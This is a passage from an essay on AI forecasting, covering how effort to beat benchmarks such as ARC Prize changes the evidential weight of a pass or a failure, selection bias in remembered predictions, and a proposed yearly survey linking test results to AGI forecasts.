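People try to break famous barriers. ARC Prize offers large sums for solving its puzzles, and laboratories build practice material for well-known benchmarks. If this effort mainly helps machines pass without the ability in question, a good test becomes a poor one, as in the second row of the first table.

Effort can also make a failure more informative. Suppose that years of work raise the chance of a pass from 10% to 30% if the obstacle is real and from 70% to 95% if it isn't. A pass now raises the forecaster's 40% only to 50%, but a failure lowers it to 23%. A barrier that remains after a determined effort to overcome it therefore deserves more weight than one nobody has tried to overcome. Companies have spent billions of dollars trying to build cars that can drive themselves anywhere, so the remaining difficulties are better evidence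 of a real obstacle than a model's low score on a new puzzle.

Naming a barrier may even help to remove it. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a better understanding of the key milestones could speed up progress towards them. Lake and Baroni's claim, for example, did not last, partly because it was useful to researchers. They overcame the barrier with a remedy they had suggested when they named it.

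People also tend to remember failed predictions better than correct ones, because a confident "never" that proved wrong is more interesting to quote than a correct prediction that nothing would happen. Suppose 100 people each say that AI will not do some task within ten years, and 80 of them are right. If writers later mention 8 of the 80 correct claims and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, a reader will see 23 claims, of which 65% were wrong, even though only 20% of the original 100 were.

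The written record was unrepresentative even before anyone selected from it. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI contained no forecast of how fast the field would progress, and that sceptical scientists may have had less reason than optimists to write about its progress. In one collection of 65 individual forecasts, about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

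Cremer's interviews avoid part of this problem because she recorded every limitation the experts named before anyone knew which would be overcome. A yearly survey could go further by asking 100 researchers, some of them sceptics, to name the most important obstacle to AGI and a test of it that someone could run within three years. Each would then give five probabilities: that the obstacle is real, that a machine passes the test if it is and if it isn't, and that AGI arrives by 2035 if it is and if it isn't. These would be enough to calculate in advance how far each test result should move their forecast. The organisers would run all 100 tests and then ask the same people for a new forecast.
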